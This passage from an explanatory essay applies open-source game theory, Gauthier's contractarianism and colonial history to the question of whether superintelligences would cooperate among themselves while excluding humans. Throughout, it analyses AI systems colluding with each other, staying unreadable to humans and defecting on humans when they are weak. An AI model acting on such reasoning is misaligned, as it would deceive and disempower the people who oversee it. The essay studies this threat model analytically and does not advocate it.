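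Critch and colleagues suggest that exploiting unconditional cooperators could benefit other cooperators. PrudentBots might drive unconditional cooperators out of existence, which would make it harder for defectors that survive by exploiting them. Whether this would happen is an open question, and Critch and colleagues say the answer may depend on how much computation PrudentBot's extra search takes. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, unconditional cooperators in repeated games usually vanish almost at once if any other player is willing to defect first.

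### Programs that reward readability

Some programs make readability necessary for cooperation. DupocBot defects if its opponent's code is too tangled for it to prove that the opponent will cooperate, even if the opponent would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see this as a useful incentive for programs to cooperate in ways that are easy to verify. DupocBot also cooperates with a broad class of programs that cooperate with anyone whose cooperation is easy to verify, so it rewards programs for rewarding readability as well as for being readable. They leave open when such programs would lead a whole population to reward readable cooperation.

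CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, so it cooperates even with an opponent it can't read.

For programs like CupodBot, greater readability can end cooperation. Two CupodBots with large budgets each find a proof that the other will defect, so both defect. Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to human institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other. If such institutions open their records, each may come to expect the other to defect, and defect for that reason. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt policies like DupocBot's before becoming more transparent.

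An agent's incentive to be readable therefore depends on which programs are already common, and it applies only to the partners the agent wants. An AI might be readable to other superintelligences but not to humans, as Soares's password example illustrates. Rewards from other superintelligences would not give it a reason to let humans read it too.

### Gauthier's "Morals by Agreement"

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a similar rule for people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive morality from self-interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier started from people who want to satisfy their own preferences and who know their own strengths and possessions. They can gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat. Gauthier argued that it is rational for them to become constrained maximisers, who keep agreements with others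 disposed to do the same, rather than straightforward maximisers, who break agreements whenever they would gain by it.

Constraint pays only if constrained maximisers can usually recognise each other. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for another constrained maximiser and suffers exploitation. In all other meetings, both sides defect and get 0. With the standard payoffs, a constrained maximiser expects 2rp − (1 − r)q and a straightforward maximiser expects 3rq, so constraint pays if

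p/q > 1 + 1/(2r).

Constrained members of a population must be more than twice as likely to recognise a partner as to be fooled by a cheat if they make up half the population, and more than six times as likely if they make up only a tenth.

Recognition is necessary in this theory but not sufficient, because an agreement has to benefit everyone in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a party must be able to contribute to what cooperation produces, or at least threaten to disrupt it. Someone who is perfectly trustworthy but has nothing to offer is therefore excluded. Gauthier added a condition that nobody may enter the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off. This removes the results of past domination, but differences in natural ability could still let some people dominate others.

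The standard objection to Gauthier's agreement is that it leaves out people whom any acceptable morality must protect. Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum, among others, raised it on behalf of people with severe disabilities, and it also applies to the global poor and to animals. This is a strong objection to the claim that Gauthier's agreement is morality. But it doesn't show that self-interested agents would behave differently, and the exclusion argument depends only on a prediction about how they would behave.

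Some replies try to protect those who would be left out. Lawrence Becker suggested that self-interested people would agree on insurance that gives a decent standard of care to anyone who needs it. But people who know they are healthy would not want to pay as much as those who are already disabled. Similarly, a superintelligence might insure itself against becoming the weaker party one day without wanting to cover those who are already weak. Andrew Cohen proposed that an outsider can gain protection through someone inside the agreement. If Bob will only agree to a deal with Jane if she accepts duties towards his dog, the dog is protected without being a party. As Julia Tanner objected, that protection depends on what Bob happens to care about. Humans would depend in the same way on an AI that cared about them.

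The philosophers Carole Pateman and Charles Mills used the idea of a contract to explain oppression. Pateman described an implicit agreement among men to dominate women, and Mills described one among white people to dominate everyone else. In both accounts, insiders cooperate partly to exploit outsiders, much as superintelligences do in the exclusion argument. A follower of Gauthier can reply that excluding people who could return benefits is irrational, because it gives up the gains from cooperating with them. But insiders who can force outsiders to work get much of that benefit without an agreement.

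Yudkowsky and Soares think humans should deal fairly with anything that can talk or choose how to respond to others' strategies, whether or not it is conscious. They ask how we would feel if aliens betrayed us because we lacked some quality that only the aliens cared about. They do not expect a superintelligence to share this principle.

### Power as the deciding factor

A rival explanation is that power decides who is included, and that readability matters only among parties too strong for the others to ignore. A small change to the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how power and readability might combine.

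Suppose that cooperating costs an AI 1 and that human cooperation is worth g to it. In the standard payoffs, g is 3. Let k be the probability that humans cooperate after inspecting an AI that will cooperate, and b the probability that they cooperate after inspecting one that will defect. The AI expects gk − 1 from cooperating and gb from defecting, so it does better to cooperate if

g(k − b) > 1.

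| Value of human cooperation (g) | How well humans tell the difference (k − b) | g(k − b) | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | cooperate |
| 30 | 0.05 | 1.5 | cooperate |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | defect |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | defect |

The more humans can offer an AI, the less accurately they need to judge whether it will keep its word. But even perfect judgement doesn't help if human cooperation is worth less to the AI than what it must give up to get it. And if humans can't tell at all whether an AI will keep its word, nothing they offer gives it a reason to do so.

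Power affects g because g counts only what the AI can't obtain without human consent. If the AI can seize a mine, the owner's agreement to sell the ore adds little to g. If the owner can destroy the mine first, g is higher. The AI must also know roughly how humans would respond, so humans have to be readable to some extent. But being readable cannot raise g, just as it didn't help system C when A and B could win without C.

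In Yudkowsky's scenario of twenty superintelligences, humans have little power and can't read the AIs, so we can't tell from it which of these would exclude them. Historical cases in which a party had power but couldn't read the others, or could read them but had little power, would be better evidence.

### The "standard of civilization"

In the nineteenth century, European states said they admitted others to international society as equals if those states could be relied on to honour reciprocal obligations. Gerrit Gong, a scholar of international relations, traced this test in *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984). A state had to have courts and published laws that protected foreigners, maintain permanent diplomatic relations and respect the laws of war. Where Europeans judged that a state fell short, they often insisted on trying their own citizens there in European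 consular courts.

Japan accepted such courts in treaties of 1858 and later rewrote its laws on European models. Britain agreed to give up its courts in July 1894, shortly before Japan's war with China began. The timing suggests that legal reform mattered, since Japan had not yet won the victories that made it a recognised military power. But it had spent decades building a modern army and navy, and Britain allied with it only in 1902, after those forces had beaten China. Gong's standard also included some capacity for self-defence. Japan became both more predictable and more dangerous to Europeans over the same years, so we can't tell from its admission which change was decisive.

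### Colonial comparisons

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis describes a tribe that loses because two colonising nations that hate each other can still bargain with each other more easily than with the tribe. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on power in their example of the treaties that European governments broke with Native American tribes. They think reputation didn't prevent these betrayals because the governments had no spotless record to protect, and because betraying strangers of another race evidently did too little harm to their later diplomacy.

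They also mention counterexamples. Some European groups mostly kept their agreements, and some of the tribes concerned still exist. Rulers have often rewarded foreign supporters generously. The East India Company backed the military commander Mir Jafar's bid to become ruler of Bengal, and he gained the title, though the company soon held the real power.

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay objected that colonisation mostly involved rivals fighting each other, with local peoples taking sides. The commenter argued that the choice of ally mattered, and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off by playing both sides. The commenter replied that they had claimed only that outcomes varied greatly.

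The Cherokee case also shows that legal reform can fail to protect a weak party. The Cherokee adopted a written constitution modelled on the US one in 1827, and in 1832 the Supreme Court upheld their sovereignty against Georgia. In 1838 American troops forced most of them off their land anyway. Their government had become easier for Americans to understand and deal with, but the Americans wanted the land more than a reliable neighbour. By then the Cherokee also had no European rival of the United States to turn to.

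These cases show that rivalry among the strong can give the weak some bargaining power, and that a treaty can fail when the balance of power shifts. They don't show how often this happens, because the examples are few and were chosen to make a point, and disease and population size also shaped the outcomes. The comparison with AI is loose too. A superintelligence might not need local guides, soldiers and trading partners as colonisers often did, so humans could have less to bargain with than the tribes had. Native leaders also had the far easier task of judging other humans, and they still couldn't rely on what a later government would do. The wars between colonisers are weak evidence that AIs would fight each other, because European governments couldn't inspect each other's intentions, as AIs might, to check that they would keep a deal to divide the land.
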